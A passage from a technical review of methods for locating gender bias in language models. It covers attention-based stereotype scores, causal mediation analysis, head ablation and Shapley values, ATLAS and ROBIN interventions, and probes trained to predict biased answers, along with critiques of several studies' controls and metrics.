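The sum rises by a third and the average falls by about 70 per cent, although the head's preference has not changed at all. Dividing by the number of tokens, as Song and colleagues did for NAS, therefore replaces one distortion with another. A better normalisation divides by the attention that the two words receive:

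$$R = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} (a_{t,S} + a_{t,A})\,\ln\frac{a_{t,S}}{a_{t,A}}}{\sum_{t \in T} (a_{t,S} + a_{t,A})}$$

*T* contains only the tokens after both words. *R* is a weighted average of the log ratio, and in this example it is 1.10 (the logarithm of 3) with or without reasoning. It becomes unreliable for heads that barely attend to either word, so it needs to appear beside the average attention the two words receive. The two numbers would also test Pearman and colleagues' conclusion that chain-of-thought balances the heads' attention between the two words. Balancing would bring *R* towards zero, while a proportional drop in attention to both words would lower only the average attention.

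A chain of reasoning often repeats the words it discusses, but SAS counts attention to only one position per option. A head that attends to "dominant" in the reasoning instead of in the option list will seem to have stopped attending to the word.

The groups also contain different questions with and without reasoning. In the paper's detailed breakdown, Qwen2.5-32B gave 45 stereotypical and 9 anti-stereotypical answers to StereoSet questions without reasoning, and 73 and 27 with it. Han points out that when training changes how often a model abstains, it also changes which questions a researcher is comparing. In one of Han's comparisons, safety training removed 827 stereotyped answers and added only 11 on questions where the model had previously abstained. The share of stereotyped answers among all answers still rose, because the training also removed most of the other answers. For attention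 scores, the remedy is to compare only questions that get the same answer with and without reasoning.

### Word frequency, split words and attention sinks

"Dominant" is a more common word than "submissive", and a head might treat common and rare words differently regardless of their meaning. The best direct evidence is old and comes from BERT. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) found almost no relationship between a word's frequency and the attention it receives (a rank correlation of 0.06). When they excluded punctuation and BERT's special tokens, the correlation was 0.28, with rarer words receiving somewhat more attention. So frequency could slightly tilt the scores if anti-stereotypical words tend to be rarer.

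Changing the gender in the question would show whether a head responds to the stereotype or only to the words. "My new female coworker is dominant" and "My new female coworker is submissive" keep the same two traits but reverse which one is stereotypical. A head that responds only to the words will keep favoring the same trait, while one that responds to the stereotype should switch.

Split words cause a mechanical error. Suppose the tokenizer keeps "dominant" whole but splits "submissive" into two pieces, and a head gives 0.20 to "dominant" and 0.10 to each piece of "submissive". The two words receive equal attention, but if the researcher scores only one piece of "submissive", the token contributes 0.30 × ln 2, or 0.21, in favour of the stereotype. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, add up the weights on all the tokens of a word or sentence,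 which avoids this error. Keeping only questions in which both words are single tokens would be stricter but would shrink the dataset.

An attention sink is a token that absorbs attention regardless of its meaning. It is usually the first token of the text, which every later token can attend to. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that sinks persist even in sequences of random tokens, and that attention to the first token of Llama-2-7B jumps at around the second layer. Dangal and Shakya accidentally measured this effect in a small Llama model. Average attention had fallen by 87 per cent at a distance of 95 tokens, but at 100 it was nearly four times its level at a distance of five. Their sampling had lined up the 100-token distance with the first token, so they had to discard that measurement.

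The first token is never one of the two words in SAS, so a sink there should mostly reduce both weights together, which shrinks a head's score without changing its direction. A tilt would appear only if one of the two words became a sink itself. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) finds further sinks in the middle of texts, but its examples come from positions beyond the thousandth token. These sinks are also weak or absent in small base models, so they seem unlikely to have caused the Qwen results. As a precaution, a researcher can set aside heads in which nearly every token attends most to the first one. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) filters out sink heads before interpreting the rest, and uses changes during training to identify those that are still becoming sinks.

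### Small value vectors

An attention head multiplies each value vector by an attention weight, so a large weight on a short vector moves little information. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives the example of a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20, which adds twice as much to the result as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much this matters in BERT by multiplying each weight by the length of the vector that the head adds to its output. Earlier researchers had found that BERT's heads put very large weights on punctuation and on the special token that separates two passages. But the vectors for these tokens were so short that the tokens contributed little. The heads seemed to put attention on them when there was nothing useful to collect.

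Ordinary words are less of a problem. Their weights and vector lengths were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of −0.06), and the lengths typically varied by about 22 per cent around a head's average. If two words get equal weights, but one vector is 22 per cent longer than average and the other 22 per cent shorter, the first contributes about 1.6 times as much, which would turn a balanced head into a moderately tilted one. Word frequency matters more for the lengths than for the weights, since rarer words had clearly longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75).

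SAS could multiply each attention weight by the vector's length instead of using the weight alone. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) combines this product with a measure of each head's effect on the output, in a model of the size that bias researchers use. Including the vector isn't always an improvement. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) found that, in a model of gene activity, a related measure based on weighted value vectors identified known links between genes less well than plain attention did. And a long vector may carry information about grammar or position, so its length doesn't show whether the head is moving a stereotype.

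### Whether attention explains outputs

These problems are part of an older dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace argued that they often don't. They showed that very different attention patterns could lead to the same prediction, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts. A head's attention to "dominant" might therefore be just one of many patterns compatible with the same answer. They also found that attention weights agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, such as gradients, which estimate how much the output would change if the input changed slightly.

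Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this is too strict a standard, because an attention pattern can be *an* explanation without being the only possible one. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which is about predicting the laws that apply to a legal case, agrees with them. But it still checks its explanations by removing the sentences with the most attention and seeing whether the prediction changes.

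The reply is convincing, because showing that a model could have reached an answer by another route does not show that it did. But the reply establishes only that attention may explain the answer. A claim that particular heads select stereotyped answers needs positive evidence.

Much of the original argument concerned small classifiers, and recent work on language models supports a position between the two. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used attention to predict which parts of a text influence a model's response, meaning that removing them makes the response less likely. Averaging attention over all heads worked badly for some models, including Phi-3.5-mini. They then removed random parts of 2,000 training texts, 32 times each, and used the results to learn how much weight to give each head. Weighted this way, attention predicted influence about as well as methods that require dozens of removals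 for every new text. So attention contains information about influence, but they needed a separate experiment to find out which heads were informative.

Dangal and Shakya increased the attention that models gave to punctuation and to words such as "of" and "the" by 16 to 24 per cent, expecting the models to make better use of earlier text. GPT-2 and the smaller Llama model did not improve, a larger Llama model may have got worse, and a fourth model had mixed results. They conclude that mean attention is largely descriptive. Their evidence is weaker than it looks because they confirmed the increase only at a distance of five tokens but looked for benefits at 40 to 90 tokens. They also changed every head at once, so their results provide little evidence about any particular head.

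The findings of Tulchinskii and colleagues are closer to gender bias. Some heads in their models attended strongly to the options and varied their attention between them, but were poor at picking the right one. An attention map can therefore make a head seem to determine the model's choice when it doesn't.

### What this means for the Qwen results

Pearman and colleagues' design rules out the simplest alternative explanations. If a head always attended more to one particular word, its score would not reverse when the answer changed. Word frequency, split words and sinks would not reverse it either, because they depend on the text and not on the answer. They could change the size of the scores, and they might add a small tilt if the groups contained different kinds of words, but they are unlikely to have produced the main pattern.

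Copying and option order remain possible explanations, since either can produce the expected pattern of positive, negative and near-zero averages. Copying is the more serious objection because it can do this whichever position the model prefers. Length effects could also affect the comparison with chain-of-thought, and the paper reports no value-weighted scores.

In their limitations section, Pearman and colleagues cite Jain and Wallace and acknowledge that the causal relationship between attention patterns and biased outputs "remains contested". This is hard to reconcile with their description of the head clusters as apparently decisive. Switching the heads off (ablation) would be a stronger test, but it would also need neutral questions, because removing a head that selects options on any subject would change the answers about gender too. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal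 Claims?* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in GPT-2. Switching off five heads reduced performance on a copying task more than switching off matched heads did, but there was only weak evidence that the harm was specific to copying.

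## Testing heads by switching them off or altering them

The simplest way to test whether a head affects a model's answers is ablation, also called masking or pruning, which sets the head's output to zero. Another way is to weaken the head, for example by halving the attention it gives to one word. A third is to replace the head's behaviour on one text with its behaviour on another.

Researchers have tried all three on gender bias, and most conclude that a minority of heads is responsible. The evidence is uneven, partly because some researchers used the same measure of bias to choose the heads and to judge the outcome.

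### Causal mediation analysis

The replacement method comes from Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, which expands the conference paper *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*. They borrowed the idea from research on medical treatments. Suppose a drug gives some patients a headache, and the aspirin they take for it also affects the disease. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin. In a language model, a changed word corresponds to the drug and an attention head to the aspirin.

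The outcome is the probability of the anti-stereotypical continuation divided by that of the stereotypical one. In the paper's example, the model reads "The nurse said that" and gives "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. When "man" replaces "nurse", the probabilities become 31.5 and 2.4 per cent, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change:

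$$\mathrm{TE} = \frac{y(\text{man})}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1 = \frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 93$$

This number reflects both stereotypes and ordinary gender information. A model with no stereotype about nurses would have a ratio of 1 for "nurse", but "man" should still make "he" much more likely. If its ratio for "man" were also 13.1, its total effect would be 12.1 rather than zero.

Vig and colleagues used this version to study individual neurons. For attention heads, they used WinoBias sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", with "was caring" as the stereotypical continuation and "was screaming" as the anti-stereotypical one. They then changed "she" to "he". These sentences are a better test of stereotypes because they don't state either person's gender, so a model without stereotypes should have about the same ratio for both pronouns and a total effect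 near zero.

To measure one head's part in the effect, the researcher runs the model on each pronoun with the head's attention weights from the other text. The ratios here are invented:

| Pronoun in the text | Source of the head's weights | Ratio | Change from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| she | "she" text | 0.50 | |
| he | "he" text | 0.60 | 0.20 (total effect) |
| he | "she" text | 0.57 | 0.14 (direct effect) |
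| she | "he" text | 0.53 | 0.06 (indirect effect) |

The direct effect is the effect of changing the pronoun while the head behaves as if it had not changed. The indirect effect is the effect of changing only the head's behaviour. In this example, the indirect effect is 0.06, or 30 per cent of the total effect of 0.20. Direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total in a system as complicated as a transformer, but in these experiments they nearly did.

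When Vig and colleagues changed all the heads at once, the indirect effect was larger than the direct effect in every version of GPT-2 except the smallest. So the heads accounted for more than half of the effect in those models, though the paper shows the exact shares only in a chart. The rest arose in other ways. For example, the vector for "he" might make "was caring" less likely regardless of the jobs in the sentence.

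In GPT-2 small, changing only 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, offsetting those among them that increased it.

One of the strongest heads was head 10 in layer 5, which attended to the stereotypical occupation. Vig had picked out the same head in 2019 by looking at attention maps, so in this case inspecting attention patterns did identify a head with a causal role. Another strong head attended to the words just after the stereotypical occupation, and a third attended to the anti-stereotypical one.

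Vig and colleagues based their main results on a filtered set of sentences, removing every sentence with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of those with a positive one. For GPT-2 small, this left 87 of 160 sentences, which implies that about 44 of the 160 had an anti-stereotypical effect. Without the filter, the average total effect falls from 0.25 to 0.12. The method also replaces only attention weights, so it measures the effect of where a head attends, not of what it copies from there.

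Nobody has yet reported this test for the clusters of Qwen heads with high Stereotype Attention Scores. The test would replace those heads' attention weights with the ones from a question about a female coworker while the model answers the one about a male coworker.

### Switching heads off

Replacing attention weights head by head takes many runs of the model. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Bias A-head?*, estimated the importance of every head in a single pass forwards and backwards through the model. Their measure of bias was the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which compares the vectors for words. For a word *w* such as "emotional", the test first computes how much closer its vector is to those of female words (*F*) than to those of male words (*M*):

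$$s(w) = \operatorname*{mean}_{f \in F} \cos(w, f) - \operatorname*{mean}_{m \in M} \cos(w, m)$$

It then compares the average for words with a female stereotype (*X*) with the average for words with a male stereotype (*Y*):

$$\mathrm{SEAT} = \frac{\left|\operatorname{mean}_{x \in X} s(x) - \operatorname{mean}_{y \in Y} s(y)\right|}{\operatorname{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w)}$$

Yang and colleagues used 222 pairs of gender words and 84 stereotyped words. For each word, they averaged the model's final-layer vectors over the word's appearances in news commentary. They then multiplied each head's output by a number normally set to 1 and calculated how fast the SEAT score would change if that number changed slightly. A positive slope suggests that switching the head off would reduce the association. In BERT-base, 45 of the 144 heads had a positive slope, though most slopes were close to zero.

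Yang and colleagues tested whether these heads respond to stereotypes by swapping the gender words in 500 sentences from a Reddit forum. In one sentence, a high-scoring head in BERT had an attention weight of 0.0167 from "emotional" to "women", which fell to 0.0073 when "men" replaced "women". Across the 500 sentences, heads with positive scores gave significantly more attention to the gender word in the stereotyped version, while the other heads showed no significant difference.

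They then switched heads off in BERT. Pseudo-perplexity, in the last column, measures how badly the model predicts hidden words, so lower is better.

| Heads switched off | SEAT | Pseudo-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 4.09 |
| 3 with the highest scores | 1.21 | 4.16 |
| 3 with the lowest scores | 1.39 | 4.20 |
| 3 at random | 1.36 | 4.13 |
| All 45 with positive scores | 1.21 | 5.75 |
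| 45 at random | 1.46 | 5.80 |

Removing random heads is an important control, because damage to any part of the model might blur its associations and lower SEAT. Random removal raised SEAT slightly, so the choice of heads mattered. But removing the three best heads lowered SEAT by only 10 per cent, and removing 42 more lowered it no further and made BERT much worse at predicting words. One likely reason is that a slope describes the effect of a small change to one head, so it can be a poor guide to the effect of removing dozens of heads completely.

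Yang and colleagues used SEAT both to choose the heads and to judge the result, so they also tried a second measure. It compares how strongly BERT associates "she" and "he" with particular words when it fills in a blank. Switching off the top 30 heads reduced the bias on all three tests. For example, the score for associating women with family and men with careers fell from 1.39 to 1.23. But with the top 10 heads off, only one of the three scores improved, and with all 45 off, the family and career score rose to 1.57. Yang and colleagues regard these results as confirmation. The results offer some independent support, but they are erratic, and Yang and colleagues report no comparison with random heads on this measure.

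### Heads that share the work

Switching off one head at a time can miss heads that do the same job. Suppose two heads both help a classifier recognise stereotypes. The classifier is right 50 per cent of the time with neither head, 60 per cent with either one, and 62 per cent with both. Removing one head lowers accuracy by only 2 points, so each seems almost useless, although removing both would lower it by 12.

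Ma, Scheible and colleagues (2023), in *Deciphering Stereotypes in Pre-Trained Language Models*, dealt with this by using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among members of a team. A head's Shapley value is its average contribution when the heads join the model in random order:

$$\phi_h = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{orders}} \big[\, v(\text{earlier heads and } h) - v(\text{earlier heads}) \,\big]$$

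Here *v* is the accuracy of the classifier when the model has only those heads. In the example, a head adds 10 points if it joins first and 2 if it joins second, so its value is the average, 6. The exact calculation would require testing every possible order, so Ma and colleagues sampled 250 of them. For a model with 144 heads, that still takes about 36,000 tests of the classifier.

Backup heads make this problem worse. They do little until another head is switched off, then take over its work, so an ablation can show no change even when the ablated head was causing the behaviour. Ma and colleagues mention that many heads have similar functions, but they do not test for backups. The GPT-2 results suggest that backup heads mattered little there, since the effect of changing all the heads together differed by at most 11.3 per cent from the sum of the individual effects. If backups had mattered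 much, the combined effect should have been much larger than that sum.

Ma and colleagues computed Shapley values for the attention heads in BERT, RoBERTa and four versions of T5, a model with separate parts for reading and writing text. They trained a small classifier on each model to label sentences as stereotypical or not, using StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, WinoBias and ImplicitStereo, a new dataset they made with ChatGPT. Between 15 and 30 per cent of the heads accounted for most of the classifiers' performance.

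Recognising a stereotype is different from applying one, since a model must represent a stereotype to reject it. The classifiers may not have recognised stereotypes either. When Ma and colleagues reversed the sentiment of sentences but kept the stereotype, classifiers trained on the three older datasets changed their answer in 66 to 92 per cent of cases. Many of the highest-ranked heads on those datasets may therefore detect negative language instead of stereotypes.

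For this reason, they used the rankings from ImplicitStereo to reduce bias, removing heads in order of rank and measuring the result on StereoSet. Unlike Yang and colleagues' main test, theirs therefore judged success with different data and a different measure from those used to choose the heads. Removing 62 heads from T5-base brought its stereotype score within 0.11 points of 50, the score of a model that prefers stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences equally often. Its score for preferring meaningful sentences also improved. However, they chose how many heads to remove by looking for the best result on StereoSet, so the reported result somewhat overstates how well the method works.

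Maximising the combined score for stereotyping and language ability can also select a damaged model. Flan-T5-base scored higher with 131 heads removed than with 11, because the drop in stereotyping outweighed the loss of language ability. A model that has lost most of its heads may show less bias because it can no longer tell the test sentences apart.

These bias experiments had no random-head control, but another test is similar. Ma and colleagues removed heads from BERT according to RoBERTa's ranking, and from RoBERTa according to BERT's. The combined score still rose above the full model's at some point, after 29 removals in BERT and 37 in RoBERTa. They suggest that the rankings partly transfer between models, but heads in separately trained models have no reason to match by number. Removing heads from roughly the right layers may be enough, or removing almost any heads may help a little.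 A comparison with random heads from the same layers would distinguish these explanations.

### Turning heads down

Weakening a head preserves more of its other functions than removing it does. Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Attention Speaks Volumes*, used this approach on ambiguous questions about two people, mostly from BBQ. Their bias ratio is the probability the model gives the more likely person divided by the probability it gives the less likely one, and a ratio of 1 counts as unbiased. The ratio ignores abstention, so a model that splits its probability evenly between "the woman" and "the man" scores the same as one that gives both an equally tiny probability because neither answer is justified.

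Their method, ATLAS, works on whole layers rather than single heads. For each question, it:

1. averages, over all the heads in a layer, the attention that the last token gives to the more likely person;
2. selects the three layers where this average is highest;
3. multiplies the attention to that person in those layers by a factor between 0.01 and 1, searching for the factor that brings the bias ratio closest to 1.

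Adiga and colleagues average $e^{1-b}$ over many questions, where *b* is the bias ratio. The score is 1 for a perfectly balanced model and 0.37 for one that always rates one person twice as likely as the other. On BBQ's gender questions, the score rose from 0.34 to 0.72 for GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and from 0.50 to 0.67 for LLaMA-3.

These gains are less impressive than they look because the method tunes the factor separately for each question, using the same ratio that is used to measure success, so almost any adjustment that can move the ratio would produce some improvement. GPT-J also switched to the other person on 54 per cent of the gender questions. Its answers were more evenly balanced between two unjustified choices, but it had not learned to abstain.

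Comparisons with other layers provide better evidence. In GPT-J, scaling the selected layers reduced the bias ratio more than scaling three random layers, the three middle-ranked layers or the three lowest-ranked layers. This shows that the choice of layer matters, but not that the selected layers contain a stereotype. Reducing attention to a person should have the largest effect where that attention is greatest, even if the preference for that person arises elsewhere in the model.

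Adiga and colleagues also tried selecting the layers with the largest difference in attention between the two people. This worked less well on the gender questions, scoring 0.62 instead of 0.72. The heads with the most lopsided attention may therefore not have the most influence, which matters for the Stereotype Attention Score because it is based on a similar comparison between two words.

Hossain, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Inclusive Language Models*, weakened individual heads permanently. They first gave each question a Context Influence score, which measures how much the context changes the model's answer:

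$$\mathrm{CI} = \sum_{o} P(o \mid \text{context, question})\,\ln\frac{P(o \mid \text{context, question})}{P(o \mid \text{question})}$$

The sum runs over the three answer options. Suppose the model gives each option a probability of one third when given only the question. If the context raises "the woman" to 0.6 and lowers the others to 0.2, the score is 0.15. If the context raises "unknown" to 0.6 instead, the score is again 0.15. So the score measures how much the context changes the model's answer, whether the answer becomes more stereotyped or more cautious.

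Hossain and colleagues then correlated this score with the largest attention weight in each head. As printed, that step cannot work in a decoder. The first token can attend only to itself, with a weight of exactly 1, so the largest weight in every head is 1 for every text and cannot correlate with the score. They presumably left out the first token or changed the calculation in some other way, but they do not say so in their definition.

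In the heads with the strongest correlations, they multiplied the matrices that produce queries, keys and values by a factor below 1. A factor of 0.8 shrinks the value vectors by a fifth and the attention scores by more than a third, because each score is the product of a query and a key. The head then spreads its attention more evenly and contributes less. They then trained the model further on balanced examples.

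Across five models, bias fell by up to 37 per cent on BBQ, 32 per cent on StereoSet and 33 per cent on CrowS-Pairs, while results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, improved by up to 10 per cent. Hossain and colleagues judged success by these benchmarks rather than by the Context Influence score, so their test is not circular as ATLAS's is. But the main results come from weakening heads and additional training together, and training on balanced examples could reduce bias by itself. The MMLU improvement is also easier to attribute to the training than to the weakened heads.

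### Removing part of a head's output

A head that carries gender information may also carry a lot of other information. Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, so tried to remove only the part of a head's output that changes with gender. The method, ROBIN, uses 1,584 pairs of WinoBias sentences that differ only in their pronouns. It ranks heads by how sensitive the pronoun's probability is to their attention weights and selects the top 20.

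For each selected head, ROBIN records the output at the pronoun in up to 400 pairs and subtracts the "she" version from the "he" version, or the reverse. It then finds the four directions that account for most of these differences. As the model runs, ROBIN removes those directions from the head's output *x*:

$$x' = x - V^\top V x$$

The rows of *V* are the four directions. A head's output has 64 dimensions in these models, so removing these four leaves 60. The same operation can be applied to hidden states, but here it affects only a few heads.

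Jahan compared this with setting the top 20 heads to zero. The gap is the average difference between the probabilities of the two pronouns, in percentage points. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and can be compared only between versions of the same model.

| Model | Gap before | Heads set to zero | ROBIN | Perplexity before | Heads set to zero | ROBIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
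| DistilBERT | 10.78 | 2.15 | 2.51 | 13.56 | 25.16 | 14.48 |
| BERT | 45.97 | 20.73 | 19.14 | 12.11 | 13.43 | 11.98 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.65 | 4.49 | 6.95 | 126.23 | 311.88 | 135.29 |
| GPT-2 | 15.34 | 10.50 | 9.78 | 71.35 | 96.31 | 75.59 |

The two approaches ranked the heads slightly differently, but at least 15 of the top 20 were the same. The smaller loss of language ability therefore comes mostly from how ROBIN changes the heads, not which ones it selects. This suggests that earlier ablations destroyed a good deal of unrelated information.

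The evidence about bias is weaker. If a model gives "he" 40 per cent and "she" 10 per cent, and altering heads reduces these to 4 and 1 per cent, the gap between them falls from 30 points to 3, although "he" is still four times as likely. The method selects heads that matter for predicting pronouns, so altering them could easily lower both probabilities. The gap also doesn't account for which pronoun fits the stereotype, so a model that preferred "he" after every occupation would have a large gap without distinguishing nurses from carpenters.

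Removing the difference between a head's outputs at "he" and at "she" also risks removing the wrong information, because that difference primarily represents gender rather than a stereotype. Jahan measured the altered models' general language ability, but not whether they could still use gender correctly where a sentence specifies it.

Jahan used WinoBias to rank the heads, find the four directions and provide the main measure of success, and acknowledges that the method may have specialised to that dataset. The separate check on StereoSet gives little evidence that the method works more broadly, since the stereotype scores of BERT, DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2 all moved slightly further from the neutral value of 50. The study also has no random-head control. Removing four random directions from the same heads would be a useful second control, because it would show whether the gender directions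 matter.

### Few heads or many?

Most of these studies describe bias as concentrated, but they differ on where it is and on how many heads count as a few.

| Study | Model | What stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 10 of 144 heads, the first six of them in layers 4 and 5 |
| Yang and colleagues | BERT-base | a few high-scoring heads, with positive scores in every layer |
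| Ma and colleagues | BERT-base | 15 to 30 per cent of heads, the strongest in layers 9 to 12 |
| Adiga and colleagues | GPT-J | layers around number 20 of 28 |

*An investigation of structures responsible for gender bias in BERT and DistilBERT* (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion. It reports that no single layer produces the bias and that all heads encode it to the same degree. Some heads stand out only for rare classes with a severe gender imbalance, and they differ each time the model is fine-tuned (trained further for a particular task). The bias was even more evenly spread in DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT.

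The findings probably disagree partly because they come from different tasks, and each could be right for its own task. Completing a sentence about a nurse and a farmer requires the model to connect a pronoun with an occupation, and a few heads that specialise in pronouns could produce most of the effect. A fine-tuned classifier can use clues throughout a text, such as names, pronouns and typically male or female activities, and different heads may respond to different clues.

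Results also depend on the measure, even when the model and sentences stay the same. BERT fills in blanks, so there is no single correct way to compute the probability of a two-word continuation such as "was caring". Vig and colleagues tried six methods on BERT-large and found total effects from 0.30 to 0.95, concentrated in a few heads with only some of the methods. Two studies of BERT-base, one by Yang and colleagues and one by Ma and colleagues, found different patterns across its layers. This is unsurprising, since one measured associations between words and the other measured how well a classifier recognised stereotypes.

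Head rankings can also depend on the dataset. When Ma and colleagues repeated their calculation with different random orders of heads, the rankings hardly changed (rank correlations of 0.96 to 0.97), but rankings from different datasets had correlations of only 0.10 to 0.42. They attribute these low correlations to the sampling of heads and to heads with similar functions. Sampling is an unlikely explanation, because repeated samples agreed closely. More probably, the datasets test different things, possibly including sentiment.

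Repeating a calculation on one trained model doesn't show whether another round of training would produce the same heads. If several heads could do a job equally well, small random differences in training may determine which one does it. That would explain why the exceptional heads in the BERT study changed after each fine-tuning. Those heads also appeared only for rare classes, where a few texts can change a ranking, so some may have been noise.

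Ma and colleagues found some evidence to the contrary when they used a ranking from one copy of BERT to remove heads from three others trained from different random starting points. Bias and language ability changed in much the same way in all of them. This could mean that the same heads take on the same roles each time, or that the choice of individual heads matters less than the ranking implies. Ranking the heads separately in each copy, and comparing the effect of removing them by rank with that of removing random heads from the same layers, would show which explanation is right.

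## Training a probe to predict biased answers

A probe can detect a pattern that no single head produces, because its input is a whole hidden state, which combines the outputs of every head and feed-forward network in the layers below. Ablation tests one head or a few at a time. To build a probe, a researcher chooses a label, a token, a layer, a classifier and a metric. Studies of gender bias differ on all five, but the label matters most because it determines what the probe measures.

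### Three labels for one sentence

Suppose a model reads "The laborer eats more than the receptionist as she is on a diet" and has to say who is on a diet. A researcher could label the hidden states in at least three ways:

| Label | Value for this item | What a successful probe finds |
|---|---|---|
| Gender mentioned | woman | gender information |
| Stereotype attached to an occupation | female, for "receptionist" | possibly a stereotype association |
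| Answer type | depends on whether the model picks the receptionist, the laborer or "unknown" | something that goes with the model's behaviour |

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) uses 340 minimal pairs for the gender label. The sentences in each pair are about a profession, trait or activity and differ only in a gender word, such as "man" or "woman". A probe can tell them apart just by recognising that word.

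The occupation label could come from the WinoBias list. Every sentence about a receptionist would then be labelled "female", whatever the pronoun. A list of 40 occupations is short enough for a probe to memorise, so the researcher would have to test the probe on occupations outside its training data. Otherwise a high score might mean only that the hidden states distinguish "receptionist" from "carpenter".

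Answer type is the only one of these labels that depends on the model. A sentence's gender and occupation labels are the same for every model, but one model may answer "the receptionist" while another abstains.

Labels that mark answers as correct or stereotypical don't always describe the model's own behaviour. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) took questions whose context gives the answer, added either that answer or the stereotypical one, and trained probes to tell which had been added. Because the researchers wrote both answers, the labels don't depend on what the model would have answered, and a probe might succeed by detecting that an answer contradicts the context.

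### A probe for correct answers

Pearman and colleagues adapted a probe designed for mathematics and logic. Reasoning models often reach an answer, reconsider it and reach another by a different route before they stop. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, asked whether the hidden states indicate which of these intermediate answers are correct.

They first cut the reasoning into chunks, starting a new one wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively". Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracted the answer from each chunk and labeled the chunk by whether that answer matched the true one. If a chunk had no answer, they merged it with the nearest one that did. They then saved the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each chunk, the only token that can attend to the whole chunk.

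Their classifier is a network with two layers:

$$p = \sigma\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(eW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2\big)$$

Here $e$ is the hidden state and $p$ is the estimated probability that the answer is correct. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the probe respond to combinations of features that a linear probe would miss. As in a linear probe, $\sigma$ turns the final sum into a probability. Zhang and colleagues trained many versions of the probe, took the ten with the best validation accuracy and kept the smallest. For 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, the one they kept had no middle layer, so a linear probe was enough.

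The loss, which training tries to minimise, is a weighted cross-entropy:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,w\,\alpha\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

The label $y_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The weight $w$ is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of correct ones, and $\alpha$ adjusts the weighting further. In one set of training chunks, 77 per cent of the answers were correct, so $w$ was 0.30. The selected probe for that set had an $\alpha$ of 2, so each correct answer counted about 0.6 times as much as a wrong one. Without such a weight, a probe could reach a fairly low loss by leaning towards "correct" every time.

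The same imbalance can make accuracy misleading. On school mathematics problems, the probe for QwQ had an accuracy of 0.83 but a macro-F1 of only 0.49. A label's F1 combines the share of its examples that the probe finds with the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are right. Macro-F1 averages these scores, so rare labels count as much as common ones. The probe found 99 per cent of the correct answers, mostly by labelling nearly every answer correct.

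Zhang and colleagues therefore relied mainly on AUC, which does not depend on how common each label is. These are the AUCs for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the output of a larger reasoning model:

| Trained on ↓ tested on → | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH (competition problems) | AIME (harder competition problems) | KnowLogic (logic puzzles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
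| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

A probe trained on GSM8K works almost as well on MATH, but is barely better than guessing on logic puzzles. Transfer also varies between models. For QwQ, a probe trained on MATH scored only 0.55 on GSM8K. If a probe can lose most of its accuracy between two sets of mathematics problems, a probe trained on one gender-bias dataset may not work on another. Pearman and colleagues trained and tested each of their probes on the same dataset, so their results don't show whether the probes transfer.

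Zhang and colleagues also tested their probe on hidden states from before the model had written its answer. On MATH, the probe's accuracy was about 65 per cent a tenth of the way through a chunk. It rose only slightly until the last tenth, when the answer was close, and peaked at 79 per cent at the end. Judging by the precision and recall they report, always guessing "correct" would have been right about 70 per cent of the time, which is better than the probe did early in the chunk.

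### Adapting the probe to gender bias

Pearman and colleagues kept the two-layer network but replaced correctness with answer type. According to their appendix, they:

1. took the model's answer to each question, with and without chain-of-thought, and appended it to the prompt;
2. chose four layers, two with high Stereotype Attention Scores, one with low scores and one at random;
3. saved the hidden state of the last token, which is the answer, at each of these layers;
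4. labelled it stereotypical, anti-stereotypical or "unknown", according to the option the model had picked;
5. used 70 per cent of the questions to train the probe, 15 per cent to tune it and 15 per cent to test it, with more weight on rare answer types.

This gave eight probes for each model and dataset. The main metric is probe fidelity, the share of test questions on which the probe's prediction matches the model's answer. A probe therefore succeeds when it correctly predicts that the model will pick the stereotypical option, even though the right answer is "unknown". The probes are trained on labels for which answer the model gave, whereas Zhang and colleagues labelled answers by whether they were true.

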